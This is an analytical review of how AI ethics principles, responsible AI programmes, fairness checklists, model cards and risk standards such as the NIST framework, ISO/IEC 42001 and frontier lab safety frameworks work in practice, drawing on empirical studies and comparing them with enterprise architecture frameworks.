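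A document can also work by drawing attention to a problem. Boyd (2020), in *Understanding and Intervening in Machine Learning Ethics*, asked 23 engineers to plan a face recognition system for a chain of jewellery shops. The training photographs were mostly of white men. Eleven of the engineers also received a datasheet, a standard document describing a dataset's origins and limits. Seven of those 11 raised an ethical issue unprompted, compared with four of the 12 without one. If datasheets had no effect, a gap at least that large would still occur by chance about one time in five, so the result is only suggestive. Engineers who notice a problem also may not change the design.

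### What people building AI agents appeal to

If developers seldom consult principles, they must decide on some other basis. For *From Values to Frameworks*, a study posted in January 2026, Roberts and Zarrin (2025) interviewed 11 people who develop, market or sell AI agents, systems that pursue a goal through many steps with little supervision. Participants discussed three hypothetical cases. In one, an agent that assigns jobs to field workers turns out to favour men, younger people and people without children, while customers use its output to set bonuses and performance ratings.

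Roberts and Zarrin had expected participants to weigh values such as fairness, privacy and safety against one another, but most rarely did. Some reasoned from the law, business results and the customer's right to choose. One software engineer compared agents to Microsoft's note-taking program and asked, "If I use OneNote to map a robbery is it OneNote's fault?" Others reasoned from technical safeguards, human approval and responsible AI policy. A few argued mainly from ethics. One product manager, who said "It doesn't need to be illegal to be wrong," did so on eight of the ten questions.

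Eleven people are too few to represent an industry, and sorting their answers took considerable judgement, which no second coder checked. For example, the paper quotes one engineering manager to illustrate design-based reasoning but elsewhere describes the same person as consistently focused on the customer. Most of the questions also asked what the participant's company should do, which encouraged people to answer as employees. But developers make these decisions as employees, so the answers may be fairly realistic. They suggest that a principle is more likely to influence most of these people once somebody has turned it into a law, a company policy or a customer's request.

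### Mittelstadt's argument

Mittelstadt (2019) offers an explanation of why principles alone have so little effect in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*. By then, at least 84 initiatives had published ethical principles for AI, and many had converged on a set close to the classic principles of medical ethics. Mittelstadt argues that this resemblance is misleading because medicine has four things that help its principles work, all of which AI development lacks.

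Doctors broadly share the aim of promoting the patient's health, and the law requires them to put the patient's interests first (a fiduciary duty). AI developers have no equivalent of a patient, and private companies owe their main duty to shareholders. Hospitals also face commercial pressure, but Mittelstadt argues that strict regulation stops them from putting it ahead of patients' interests.

In *The User-first Approach to AI Ethics*, Carroll, Zhou and colleagues (2025) cite surveys in which AI developers report pressure to put performance and innovation ahead of ethics. They hoped that customers' preferences might give companies a commercial reason to follow ethics principles, and tested those preferences with 829 people in four countries. Participants as a whole favoured privacy, fairness and transparency, but the largest group, 47 per cent, had no particular preference for any principle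 except responsibility. Customer demand therefore looks like a weak substitute for a duty of care.

Disagreement about what principles require is probably less of a problem for severe risks. People disagree in good faith about what fairness requires, but hardly anyone at an AI lab wants its model to help build a biological weapon. Staff may still disagree about how much delay the risk justifies.

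Medicine built its norms over centuries, often after terrible failures. The Nuremberg Code of 1947 followed Nazi human experiments, and the Belmont Report of 1978 followed abuses such as the Tuskegee syphilis study. AI developers come from many disciplines and may never see the people their systems affect. They also work with words such as "fairness" and "dignity", which people can all endorse while meaning incompatible things by them.

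AI developers have had only a few more years to build such a history, but a shared vocabulary is forming. *Competing Visions of Ethical AI* (Wilfley, Ai and Sanfilippo, 2026) examined 424 articles on OpenAI's website from 2015 to mid-2025. Only 16 contained any form of the word "ethics". "Safety" and related words appeared 687 times in 2024 alone, and "risk" 386 times. Wilfley and colleagues think the debate has narrowed and that ethics is used mainly as rhetoric. A more favourable reading is that safety is a better basis for professional norms because engineers can test some claims about it. Word counts from a company's website can't show whether its developers hold any norms.

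Medicine has proven methods for turning a principle into a decision about a particular patient, including ethics committees, precedents and detailed policies. Mittelstadt notes that doctors rarely cite the high-level principles. In 2019, AI developers had methods for bringing values into design, but researchers had studied them mostly in universities, where people have more time for ethics than in companies with launch deadlines.

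The premise that developers lack proven methods for applying ethics principles has weakened most. Developers now have datasheets, risk standards and, at some labs, capability thresholds, which turn a vague duty to prevent harm into something they can test. But these methods are still not proven, since Boyd's trial of datasheets involved 23 people and controlled experiments remain very rare in research on responsible AI.

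**Accountability.** A negligent doctor can be sued for malpractice or lose the licence to practise. The ACM can expel a member, but the expelled member can keep writing software because most countries don't require a licence for it. Mittelstadt cites a meta-analysis by Kish-Gephart, Harrison and Treviño (2010), which pooled the results of earlier studies. It found that the mere existence of a code had no discernible effect on unethical behaviour at work, and that codes had an effect only when organisations built them into their culture and enforced them.

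Law has since begun to fill part of this gap. The European Union's AI Act of 2024, for example, puts duties on companies that provide AI models. It does not license the individuals who build them, so an AI developer still has much less to lose personally than a doctor.

Mittelstadt's conclusion that principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI is easy to accept, because they guarantee nothing in medicine either. The more interesting claim, that principles will have little effect on AI without the four conditions, is harder to establish from one profession. Medicine acquired its principles, laws and licensing boards together, so we can't tell from its history how much each contributed or whether a field could manage with two of the four conditions. The meta-analysis is better evidence because it compares many workplaces, and it supports the fourth condition most directly.

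### Could principles work slowly?

Defenders of principles reply that principles work indirectly, by changing what a profession regards as normal, so that its members apply detailed rules with more care. Under the same written rule on consent, a doctor who believes in patients' autonomy will make sure that a patient understands an operation, while one who thinks that the doctor knows best may just collect a signature.

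Principles may also shape a company's priorities. Once a firm has publicly promised fairness, its managers find it easier to justify hiring someone to work on it, and that person can raise objections in meetings years later. Staff may also press an employer to keep its promises. Mittelstadt saw some hope in the protests at Google, which decided in 2018 not to renew a Pentagon contract that had upset its employees. Those protests show that employees' convictions can affect a business decision, but not that written principles produced those convictions.

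McNamara and colleagues could not have detected any of this, because their participants saw the code for only minutes. The reply is therefore consistent with the experiments, but it is hard to refute, because a defender can always say that the effect takes more time. The effect was slow in medicine, where the American Medical Association's first code, from 1847, took a paternalistic view of patients, and respect for their autonomy grew gradually over more than a century. To test the idea for AI, researchers would need to follow companies for years, record whom they hire and which projects they drop, and compare firms that published principles early with similar firms that published them late.

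## What have responsible AI programmes changed inside companies?

Unlike a code of ethics on its own, a responsible AI (RAI) programme has people whose job is to apply it. Since about 2023, this work has become more routine at many of the companies researchers have studied. There is much less evidence that it changes which products companies release, and RAI staff often have to persuade product teams to act on their findings.

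### From individual advocates to routine work

Deng and colleagues' review of 161 studies is the broadest account. They started with 45 papers they already knew, searched several databases, and followed citations until they found nothing new. They kept peer-reviewed papers published up to August 2025 that had gathered evidence from practitioners, and excluded those that only proposed a tool. When they grouped the findings by theme, they saw a difference between studies published up to 2022 and those published since 2023, which they illustrate with three kinds of work.

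Fairness testing checks whether a model treats some groups worse than others, for instance by rejecting qualified women more often than equally qualified men. In the early studies, many practitioners had never done it. Those who had were usually reacting to a public scandal or following their own conscience, and some found biases by accident. Since 2023, many practitioners have described established in-house procedures. Smith and colleagues found that fairness specialists had built dedicated testing pipelines. Voria and colleagues found that testing had become a habit for some developers, especially where employers supported them in learning the tools. Some teams now look for bias in the training data while still deciding what the model should predict.

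Explainability work helps people see why a model produced a given output, such as which details of a loan application led to a refusal. Hong and colleagues interviewed 22 practitioners for a 2020 study and found that they were improvising because their companies had no process for this work. Practitioners in Germany whom Habiba and colleagues interviewed in 2025 described formal requirements from regulators, customers, risk managers and company ethics policies. Teams have also started to adapt standard tools such as SHAP and LIME, which estimate how much each input contributed to a prediction, so that the results suit the people who read them.

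Documentation records how a team built and tested a model and what the model is for. In studies up to 2022, it was often missing or incomplete. Passi and Jackson, who did fieldwork in a company, found that poor notes on why a team had chosen its metrics made the model's results hard to explain. More recent studies describe designated staff who keep records, including internal databases of failures that users have reported. At some companies, good documentation now counts towards an employee's performance targets.

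Most of these findings are about whether staff do the work, which is the "performed" level of uptake. There is less evidence for the "decisive" level. Some companies have set up boards to review their algorithms, but Deng and colleagues report that these boards are still fairly rare and often lack clear authority or a place in the development process.

### What privacy law taught developers

In studies from 2019 to 2022, many developers did not see fairness or explainability as relevant to their jobs, and some believed their work raised no ethical issues. Privacy was the exception. Developers knew about it from the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in 2018, and from a similar law in California, but they usually thought of it as a general software issue and seldom connected it with AI.

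Deng and colleagues found consistently higher awareness of responsible AI among European practitioners, who often said they had learned about it through the GDPR. Practitioners in the United States and Britain more often credited company policies or public debate. Four surveys in the review asked practitioners to rank their responsible AI concerns. Privacy came first in all four, while the rankings of fairness and transparency varied.

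The law probably caused some of this awareness, since practitioners cite it and their highest-ranked concern is the one with the strongest law behind it. Comparisons between countries are less convincing because countries differ in other ways. For example, studies of German and Norwegian practitioners also attribute awareness to traditions of giving workers and users a say in how companies operate.

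Practitioners who are aware of responsible AI do not always have the skills to practise it. Sarathy and colleagues (2023) found that practitioners often lacked a basic understanding of differential privacy, a technique that adds random noise to results so that nobody can work out one person's data from them. A few studies looked at finance, recruitment and healthcare, where privacy and anti-discrimination laws already applied. This legal pressure often led companies to make fairness testing a formal requirement, but they rarely assigned anyone who knew how to do it.

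### What practitioners still lack

More than 120 of the 161 papers report that companies give responsible AI a lower priority than other AI development. Practitioners describe understaffed teams that have to fit their tests into schedules set by product managers. In studies by Lancaster and colleagues (2024) and Smith and colleagues (2025), practitioners said they had time only for superficial bias checks. Start-ups have an even harder time because they are under pressure to survive and have no dedicated responsible AI team.

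More than 120 papers also report that people who do RAI work lack the expertise for it. Balayn and colleagues (2023) found that many practitioners ran every fairness metric in a toolkit without understanding them, then picked some to argue that the model was fair. In an earlier study by Deng and colleagues, some participants tried to remove bias by deleting the sex column from the data. This often fails because a model can infer sex from other details, such as a degree from a women's college. *Practitioner Insights on Fairness Requirements in the AI Development Life Cycle* (2025), an interview study published after the review's cut-off date, still found that practitioners defined fairness inconsistently. It recommends training so that they don't confuse fairness with accuracy. Testing done this way leaves a means–ends gap, because teams carry out the tests without reliably making the model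 fairer.

A third complaint, made in more than 100 papers, is that guidance is too abstract for daily work. Bughin (2024) surveyed over 1,000 senior executives in the United States and Europe and found that their companies struggled to apply published guidelines, largely because the guidelines didn't correspond to specific stages of development. Some teams have adapted general frameworks, including the one from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, to their own processes. Most tools examine a finished model's outputs and offer little help with earlier choices, such as what the model should predict or who should label the data.

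These totals show how often researchers report a problem, not how many companies have it. A paper based on a dozen interviews counts as much as a survey of a thousand executives. Researchers also tend to ask about obstacles. Ali and colleagues, for example, told their interviewees that they were interested in organisational barriers, so they were likely to hear about some. Still, the complaints have continued through six years of research, including at companies that now have dedicated RAI staff.

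### How solid is the before-and-after comparison?

The evidence of progress comes mainly from interviews with practitioners, with an average of 27 participants per study, and almost none comes from controlled experiments. Practitioners who agree to be interviewed may come from companies that do responsible AI work unusually well.

Differences between the samples are a bigger problem. Suppose researchers interviewed 27 ordinary developers in 2020 and found three who tested for fairness. If they interviewed 27 fairness specialists in 2024 and found 20 who did, testing would seem to have spread even if no developer had changed how they worked. Some of the later evidence is open to this objection. Smith and colleagues' finding about dedicated pipelines, for example, came from fairness specialists. But companies now employ more of these specialists, which is a real change.

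Vaast (2025) interviewed the same 26 practitioners in 2020 and 2023. The practitioners saw a broad shift towards treating AI ethics as important, whatever their own experience of responsible AI work. This is probably the best evidence in the review that attitudes changed, but it offers little evidence of whether their companies tested or released models differently. The launch of ChatGPT in late 2022 had also made AI a subject of public argument, so we can't credit the change to company programmes.

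The reviewers have a stake in the subject too. Five of the nine work at Microsoft Research, and all nine had already published studies that met the review's criteria. Microsoft sells AI products and created Fairlearn, one of the fairness toolkits whose growing use the review describes. These ties may have inclined the reviewers to see progress, although they also report much that is unflattering to large technology companies. The review contains at least one careless inconsistency, giving the share of studies with US participants as about 80 per cent in one place and 38 per cent in another.

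Most of the studies concern models that predict or classify, such as those used for credit scoring, and few cover generative AI. Deng and colleagues call for research inside OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind, where the pace and the stakes may produce different problems. The findings therefore apply more to a bank or a software company than to a frontier lab.

### One checklist in detail

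Checklists have a mixed record in other fields, although they should be easier to use than a set of principles because they tell people what to do and when. Surgeons at first refused to use them, and misuse of cockpit checklists contributed to several airline crashes in the 1980s. Aircraft manufacturers had often written the cockpit lists, airlines seldom adapted them, and pilots skipped items that seemed redundant.

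Madaio, Stark and colleagues (2020), in *Co-Designing Checklists to Understand Organizational Challenges and Opportunities around Fairness in AI*, tried to avoid this by writing a fairness checklist with 48 practitioners from 12 technology companies. They interviewed some of the practitioners about their work, then held two rounds of workshops in which participants marked items as easy or difficult and suggested changes. The checklist covers six stages of a project: envision, define, prototype, build, launch and evolve. An early item is to list everyone the system might affect. A later one is to fix any harms that user tests reveal or, if the team can't, to document why and consider abandoning the system.

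The checklist sets no pass mark. Some participants had worried that teams would game a numerical target, and the researchers wanted the items to start discussions. But without a pass mark, no project can fail the checklist, so somebody still has to decide when a bad answer should stop a release.

Participants said that fairness work depended on individuals who cared about it and suffered socially for raising it. One described being "this annoying squeaky wheel". Participants hoped that an official list would let people raise problems without looking like troublemakers. One had seen this happen with accessibility, the work of making software usable by people with disabilities. According to this one person's recollection, teams at first released products despite accessibility problems, but later held products back until they had fixed them.

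Neither the 2020 study nor its 2024 follow-up measured how much practitioners used fairness checklists. Yet the review by Deng and colleagues cites the first as evidence that practitioners rarely used them in their daily work, and the second as evidence of a "notable shift" towards using them. The 2020 study was about designing a new checklist. In the follow-up, *Tinker, Tailor, Configure, Customize*, Madaio, Chen and colleagues (2024) asked 13 practitioners from seven organisations to adapt that checklist to their own projects while thinking aloud. Only three had used it before. Wallach and Vaughan co-wrote the review and both checklist studies, so the mistake is surprising. It is also a reason for caution about the review's other comparisons between early and late studies.

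The follow-up is more useful for showing the work involved in adapting a general document. Participants started by adapting the content. One, who worked on healthcare models, described adding items about protecting patients' information and going through the list with the team in a half-day meeting at the start of a project. Others wanted to skip stages that didn't apply to them, or to regroup the items from the six stages under themes such as testing and affected groups.

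The list also had to reach people during their normal work. One participant favoured adding it to existing reviews, because colleagues were already tired of filling in forms. Using a privacy review for this saves effort, but the researchers warn that staff may then treat fairness as just another privacy question. Other participants wanted the items to appear in the software they used for planning and releasing code, which would be hard to do in some companies' in-house tools.

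Turning a question into a task was harder. One item is the question of whom the system will give power to or take power from. A participant loved this question but expected colleagues to ask what they were supposed to do about it. If the product were software for scheduling hospital shifts, the task might be: "By 1 March, the user researcher interviews ten nurses and reports whether they could still refuse a shift." Somebody has to write a task like that for each relevant item, choose the person and the date, and decide which other work can wait.

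It was often unclear who should adapt the list. Participants mostly expected product managers to do it, because they already handled compliance, but those managers would need help from data scientists. Many participants did not know who could declare an item complete or decide whether a bad result should stop the project. One wanted a responsible AI adviser with the authority to approve the work. Another feared that a compliance officer would turn the exercise into busywork.

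Madaio and colleagues point out that designers of such resources often tell users to customise them without explaining how, and that their own checklist had done the same. Critics of TOGAF made the same complaint about its manual. One difference is that teams' discussions may be useful in themselves. One participant's team had decided early on when a model should include race or gender, and could refer back to that conversation when the question came up again.

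A checklist doesn't help if nobody wants to use it. In *Towards a Non-Ideal Methodological Framework for Responsible ML* (2024), an interview study, seven participants said that practitioners often had no incentive to discuss the questions that checklists raise. A data scientist at a consultancy said, "unless fairness comes as a requirement, we don't do it."

### Responsibility without authority

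The people who most want product teams to use these tools usually lack the authority to require it. Rakova, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Where Responsible AI meets Reality*, interviewed 26 people who did responsible AI work at 19 organisations in late 2019. Fourteen worked on their projects alone, and 11 did the work in addition to their official jobs. Some of these volunteers struggled to present the work in their performance reviews.

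In a typical case, a responsible AI employee might find that a speech recognition product makes twice as many mistakes with some accents as with others. Fixing the problem would take a month, but the product team controls the schedule, and its managers earn their bonuses by launching on time and attracting users. The employee can't delay the launch and can only try to persuade the team that the fix is worth a month. The benefit is hard to prove, because if the fix works, the complaints never arrive. On the next product, the employee has to persuade a different team. If each team takes three weeks to persuade, one person can reach about 17 teams a year.

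Interviews by Ali and colleagues show why ethics staff so often fail to persuade product teams to act on their advice. Product teams were mostly friendly and said they wanted to help, but leaders had not given ethics staff the authority or resources to follow through. Companies organised their work around product launches, so a recommendation that might delay one could easily go unaddressed. They also rewarded measurable results, which ethics staff struggled to produce. Frequent reorganisations broke up the relationships these staff relied on, and a new manager might never have heard of an agreement that had taken months to reach.

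Staff in this position look for arguments that managers already accept. Some of the people Rakova and colleagues interviewed asked in meetings what would happen if ProPublica, an investigative news organisation, found out about a problem. Others argued that fixing a fault before launch costs less than fixing it afterwards. One collected screenshots of a system's worst outputs and sent them to influential colleagues. More recent studies in Deng and colleagues' review describe another tactic that seems to work. Teams took explainability more seriously once staff could point to customers who were asking for it.

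This way of working puts the risk on individuals. When no company rule requires a test, the person who runs it is choosing to slow down colleagues rather than just doing a job. Ali and colleagues found that ethics staff, especially those from marginalised backgrounds, took on considerable personal risk by speaking out. Four of their 25 interviewees refused to be recorded because they feared for their positions. Some of the people Rakova and colleagues interviewed had left their organisations by October 2020, though the researchers don't give their reasons.

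Persuasion sometimes succeeded. At several organisations, volunteers investigated possible bias in models being prepared for release, and their results led their companies to set up full-time teams. This effect was decisive because it changed a budget, but the volunteers acted before any formal programme existed.

Both studies rely heavily on the accounts of people who work on RAI. Ali and colleagues interviewed only four people who worked on machine learning without an ethics role, and Rakova and colleagues recruited only people involved in RAI. A product manager might say that some of the rejected recommendations were vague or wrong. The interviews also took place before many companies created dedicated RAI jobs. The later studies in Deng and colleagues' review suggest that conditions have improved somewhat, but practitioners still report burnout and far fewer staff for RAI than for product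 development.

Rakova and colleagues also ran a workshop at a machine learning conference, where several groups proposed letting individuals and committees veto an AI system, with no one able to overrule them. The attendees had chosen to come because they cared about the subject, and nobody tested the idea. A veto would spare RAI staff from persuading each team, but formal power may not be enough. US Defense Department officials had a similar power over business systems and approved most of them on thin evidence.

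### What model cards contain

Documentation is the easiest part of this work to measure from outside, because researchers can count documents without relying on interviews. One example is the model card, which describes a model's uses, performance and limits. Many developers publish these cards on Hugging Face, a website where companies, academics and hobbyists share models.

Model cards have become more common on Hugging Face. *What's documented in AI?* (2024) found them for 42.8 per cent of the 74,970 models on the site in October 2022. The models with cards accounted for 90.5 per cent of downloads. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) counted 1,247,149 cards, covering 67 per cent of about 1.86 million models, but the median card was only about 238 words long and the shortest had 11 characters. Software that creates a basic card automatically may explain part of the increase.

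The contents of the cards are uneven. *The State of Documentation Practices of Third-party Machine Learning Models and Datasets* (2023) examined a sample of 378 cards and found almost nothing on ethical considerations or caveats. *Model Hubs and Beyond* (2025) reviewed the cards of 500 models by hand and found that 91 per cent lacked complete information about uses and other details. In the most recent study, *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025), more than 90 per cent of 100 cards covered the model's architecture, evaluation metrics and computing requirements. About 60 per cent listed unsuitable uses, and only about 20 per cent included anything on interpretability, which is how people can understand the model's workings.

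Developers seem to write down what they already know from building the model and leave out what would take extra investigation. The studies chose and scored their cards differently, so comparing them doesn't show whether the typical card has improved. *Model Hubs and Beyond* found only a weak correlation between a card's completeness and its model's performance, so a complete card isn't a reliable sign of a good model.

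These figures are an imperfect guide to company programmes. Many people who upload models to Hugging Face have no employer telling them to document anything, and a company may keep much better records internally than it publishes. But the figures show that a documentation format can spread widely while the sections most relevant to safety remain thin, which a count of cards alone would not reveal.

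### Is "gap" the right word?

In *Beyond the principle-practice gap*, Do-Ngoc and Carmel (2026) dispute the assumption behind most of this research that companies have principles and then fail to live up to them. They interviewed 14 people who design, evaluate or govern AI systems for fighting human trafficking, including police officers, software developers, researchers and staff of civil society groups. All of them cared about preventing exploitation, but they disagreed about what a responsible system should do.

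Do-Ngoc and Carmel argue that people work out what a principle requires as they deal with particular data and users, rather than handing engineers a finished commitment to implement. Their professions affect which problems they notice. An investigator may look first for evidence that will support a prosecution, while someone who works with survivors may worry first about exposing them to further harm. Some concerns end up in the design, and others get narrowed, postponed or dropped.

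Many of the important choices look purely technical. For example, a team training a model to find trafficking victims by scanning escort advertisements has to decide which features of an advertisement count as signs of trafficking. Do-Ngoc and Carmel cite research showing that features used for this purpose also appear in advertisements for consensual sex work. Whoever chooses the features therefore helps decide which innocent people may come under police surveillance, perhaps without thinking of it as an ethical question.

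The argument is a useful correction to studies that attribute the gap to careless engineers, but the gap remains. If a designer thinks a system needs a safeguard and the organisation drops it, the finished product still differs from the designer's judgement. The setting also limits what we can conclude about ordinary companies. Do-Ngoc and Carmel chose a field where people share a social purpose, and they accept that commercial incentives may explain much of the divergence at technology firms.

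Their account helps explain why a review just before launch can achieve so little. By then, the team in the trafficking example has already chosen its features and trained the model on them. A reviewer who tests only the outputs can measure how often the model agrees with those choices, but would need to check the original advertisements to learn whether the choices made sense.

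## Are general AI risk standards like enterprise architecture frameworks?

General AI risk standards are like enterprise architecture frameworks in most respects. A company that doesn't want to design its own responsible AI programme can adopt one, such as the AI Risk Management Framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) or ISO/IEC 42001. Like TOGAF, both were written by outside bodies for organisations of every kind, and a company can truthfully claim to use either one without having done anything in particular. Unlike TOGAF, ISO/IEC 42001 includes an audit of the organisation itself. Frontier safety frameworks resemble TOGAF much less, and some of the differences make them harder to follow.

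### How NIST's framework works

NIST splits its four functions into 19 categories and those into 72 outcomes, each a sentence describing something an organisation should have in place. The *govern* outcomes apply to the whole organisation and cover, for instance, who answers for which risks and whether anyone keeps a list of the AI systems in use. The *map*, *measure* and *manage* outcomes mostly apply to individual systems.

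Suppose a company sells software that ranks job applicants. To map the risks, its team writes down what the software is for, who will use it and whom it could harm, including applicants who never find out that a program ranked them. To measure the risks, the team chooses metrics, runs tests and finds that the software shortlists 30 per cent of men but 24 per cent of equally qualified women. To manage the risks, someone with authority decides whether the project should go ahead, and the team plans how to narrow the gap, monitor the product and switch it off if necessary.

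A team that did all of this would produce a description of the system, a set of test results and a recorded decision. But the framework is voluntary, and NIST lets users choose which outcomes to pursue and how much risk to accept. One company could halt the product over the six-point gap and another could ship it, and both would have followed the framework. In July 2024 NIST added a profile for generative AI with about 200 more specific actions, which are also optional.

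### What an ISO/IEC 42001 auditor checks

ISO/IEC 42001 sets requirements for a management system, meaning the policies, roles and routines an organisation uses to manage some area of its work. It is structured like the older standards for quality (ISO 9001) and information security (ISO/IEC 27001), so a company that meets one of those already has much of what it needs. Managers must adopt an AI policy and assign responsibilities. Staff must assess the risks and, separately, the possible effects of AI systems on individuals and society. The company must also audit itself and correct the faults it finds. An annex lists 38 controls covering areas such as data quality, testing and information for users, and the company must record which ones it applies and justify leaving any out.

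The company with the ranking software would therefore need a written policy, both assessments, documented criteria for its tests, and minutes showing that managers had reviewed the results. An outside certification body examines all this, returns for yearly surveillance audits, and repeats the full audit after three years. The auditor mainly checks that the company has suitable procedures and follows them. The standard sets no limit on the gap between men and women, so a company that chose a lenient limit and kept to it could still earn a certificate, although a good auditor might question the choice.

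Auditors also work from samples. If a company has 40 AI systems and skipped the impact assessment for four of them, an auditor who picks five systems at random has a 57 per cent chance of missing all four. A certificate is therefore good evidence that the paperwork exists, some evidence that people do the work it describes, and weak evidence that the work ever changes a design or a release.

### Uptake in 2025 and 2026

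NIST doesn't certify organisations, so any estimate of how many use its framework has to rely on what companies say about themselves.

The ISO Survey, the official yearly count of valid certificates, included ISO/IEC 42001 for the first time in its 2025 edition, according to *ISO Survey 2025* (2026) by Global ACI, the international association of accreditation bodies. Global ACI highlighted the largest standards, including ISO 9001, which had 1,611,729 certificates at the end of 2025, about half of the 3.28 million in the survey. ISO/IEC 27001 is a fairer comparison for a new and specialised standard. It had 96,709 certificates in 2024, nearly 20 years after its publication, according to Global STD (2025).

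Earlier counts of organisations certified to ISO/IEC 42001 are hard to trust. Explore Agentic and AI Era's *ISO/IEC 42001*, two websites that name no author, both report more than 100, but one gives that figure for January 2026 and the other for mid-2025.

Most of the other evidence comes from companies that hold certificates or sell them. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, announced its certificate in November 2024 and reported that a surveillance audit a year later had produced no findings. The certificate covers four services, including Bedrock, which gives customers access to models from several companies. A clean audit means the auditor found no breach of the standard in the records and practices it examined, which is different from testing whether the models are safe. AWS obtained its certificate eight months before ISO (2025) published ISO/IEC 42006, which sets requirements for the organizations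 that do these audits.

Many of the announcements are about being first. AWS was the first major cloud provider to announce a certificate, and the Saudi standards authority was the first organisation in its country to get one from the certifier BSI, according to BSI's *SASO is first organization in Saudi Arabia to achieve AIMS certification* (2026). These claims suggest that certificates have publicity value, but they give little information about what the organisations did to earn them.

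Accounts differ on why companies adopt standards and seek certification. IT Brief Australia quotes Jose Bishop, chief executive of A Good Certification Group, as saying that companies have long viewed certification as "something businesses have to get to remain commercially competitive". Bishop was speaking of certification in general, and was promoting a service meant to improve on it. CEN-CENELEC's *IFAN publishes full report of International Standards Users Survey 2025* describes a survey with 861 responses, in which standards users named quality and safety as their main reasons for adopting standards. They also cited regulation and suppliers' requirements, and people explaining their own motives may well prefer to mention safety first.

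To find out what engineers do differently under a standard, researchers would have to watch them or examine their records. Such research is rare in this field. Of the 161 studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed, only three used contextual inquiry, in which researchers observe people at work and question them about it. Certificates would allow a good comparison because they have dates and limited scope. A researcher with internal access to AWS could measure how often teams on the four certified services ran and acted on tests before and after November 2024, then compare the change with that at its other AI services. The researcher would need to consider that a company may certify its best-run services first.

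### Where the resemblance to TOGAF holds

| | TOGAF | NIST AI Risk Management Framework | ISO/IEC 42001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended users | Any organisation | Any organisation | Any organisation that provides or uses AI |
| Tailoring | Architects adapt the method | Users choose among 72 outcomes | Companies choose controls but must justify leaving any out |
| Certificates for individuals | Yes | None from NIST | Yes, from private companies |
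| Certificates for organisations that use it | None | None | Yes |
| What "we use it" implies | No particular act | No particular act | No particular act, unless the company holds a certificate |

NIST's framework is the closer match. One company might write a two-page policy with the four functions as headings, while another runs dozens of tests on every product. Both could say on a survey that they use the framework, just as the Australian university could for TOGAF. Adapting NIST's framework may be sensible, but it means we have to look at each team's version to learn what the team does.

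ISO/IEC 42001 handles tailoring better than TOGAF does. Kotusev complained that after 2011 nobody could say whether an adapted TOGAF was still TOGAF. A company that adapts ISO/IEC 42001 must record what it left out and why, and an auditor reads the explanation. The nearest precedent is the US Defense Department's compliance check, which most systems passed on little evidence. An ISO auditor at least examines some of the underlying records, though the company being audited pays for the audit.

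A similar industry has formed around both kinds of framework. KPMG's *ISO/IEC 42001 Certification* (2025) guides companies through the standard, and KPMG Canada (2026) obtained its own certificate and told clients it could share the experience. TRECCERT sells ISO/IEC 42001 certificates to individuals. In November 2025 BSI was already calling the market for AI certification crowded. These firms earn their fees whether or not a client's products change, so the industry's growth isn't evidence that the standard works. Their work can still have value (companies pay their financial auditors too).

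General AI risk standards differ most from enterprise architecture frameworks in who asks for them. Customers rarely ask to see a supplier's enterprise architecture, but they can make an AI certificate a condition of buying. This should lead more suppliers to adopt ISO/IEC 42001, at least to the extent of keeping the required records. The EU's AI Act may lead customers in Europe to care more about EN 18286, a European standard for quality management under the Act. That standard appeared in summer 2026, according to Dr. Datenschutz's *ISO 42001 jetzt auf Deutsch*.

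### Where frontier safety frameworks differ

Frontier labs write their own frameworks, which should make everyday use more likely. A lab can start from tests it already runs, and an engineer puzzled by a clause can ask the person who wrote it. The Australian university's architects also followed processes they had designed themselves. Writing your own framework isn't enough to ensure everyday use, though, since the Defense Department wrote its own too. A lab's own framework is also less likely to hold when it becomes inconvenient, because the lab can rewrite it but can't amend ISO/IEC 42001.

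Labs' frameworks are also shorter and more specific than TOGAF, which runs to hundreds of pages. The leading labs' frameworks of 2025 ran to a few dozen at most and named the dangers to test for. This should make engineers more likely to follow them, for the same reason that one sentence about storing passwords securely improved programmers' code. But *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, 2025) compared five labs' frameworks with international risk standards and found that the labs tended to leave unclear how test results translate into a level of risk. Specifying tests is therefore more likely to get engineers to run them than to make the results affect decisions.

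A lab also releases far fewer major models in a year than the Defense Department has business systems, so reviewers can spend days or weeks on each model. This should raise uptake of the standards, although the advantage shrinks as labs release models more often.

However, the purpose of a frontier safety framework is likely to reduce its uptake. Enterprise architecture is meant to coordinate departments, while a safety framework may require a lab to delay or withhold a product that it badly wants to sell. Managers are likely to resist that more than they resist drawing diagrams. But holding back a product requires less cooperation than coordinating departments. A shared customer database is of little use if half the departments keep their own, whereas a single executive can stop a release if they have the authority and are willing to use it.

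Much of the benefit of restraint goes to people outside the lab, which should also lower uptake. Suppose a delay would cost a lab $50 million and prevent an expected $500 million of harm, of which only $25 million would fall on the lab through lawsuits and lost customers. The harm prevented would be ten times the cost of the delay, but the lab would recover only half that cost. By contrast, an insurer that merges its duplicate databases keeps most of the savings. This difference may not matter much, because organisations often failed to carry out their architecture plans even when they stood to gain. Outsiders with something to lose can also put pressure on a lab through governments, journalists or its own staff. If Meyer and Rowan are right, labs would respond to that pressure more readily by publishing policies than by delaying releases.

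### What standards and lab frameworks could take from each other

Ziosi and colleagues, from Oxford's Martin AI Governance Initiative and elsewhere, examined the 2025 frameworks of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. They compared them with ISO 31000, which covers risk management in general, ISO/IEC 23894, which applies it to AI, and a few safety standards. They excluded ISO/IEC 42001 because a management system covers more than risk, so their findings apply to it only indirectly.

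Ziosi and colleagues mainly criticize the labs' risk thresholds. In aviation, catastrophic failures must occur less than once per billion flight hours, and engineers can use that figure to work out how reliable each part has to be. Labs mostly describe a disaster to avoid, and seldom explain how likely or severe it would have to be to count as unacceptable. As a result, nobody can tell whether a lab's top level for biological weapons represents the same amount of risk as its top level for cyberattacks. Aviation had decades of flights and crashes to learn from, though, and there is no comparable record for AI catastrophes. Ziosi and colleagues don't insist on numbers, but they want labs to justify the thresholds they choose.

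The standards also call for a systematic search for new risks, while many labs work mainly from a fixed list. They require top management to provide enough resources for risk management, which most of the labs' documents leave vague or don't mention. This last gap probably matters most for uptake, because a lab can improve its definitions without changing how anyone works, and testers with no time will do superficial tests however good the definitions are.

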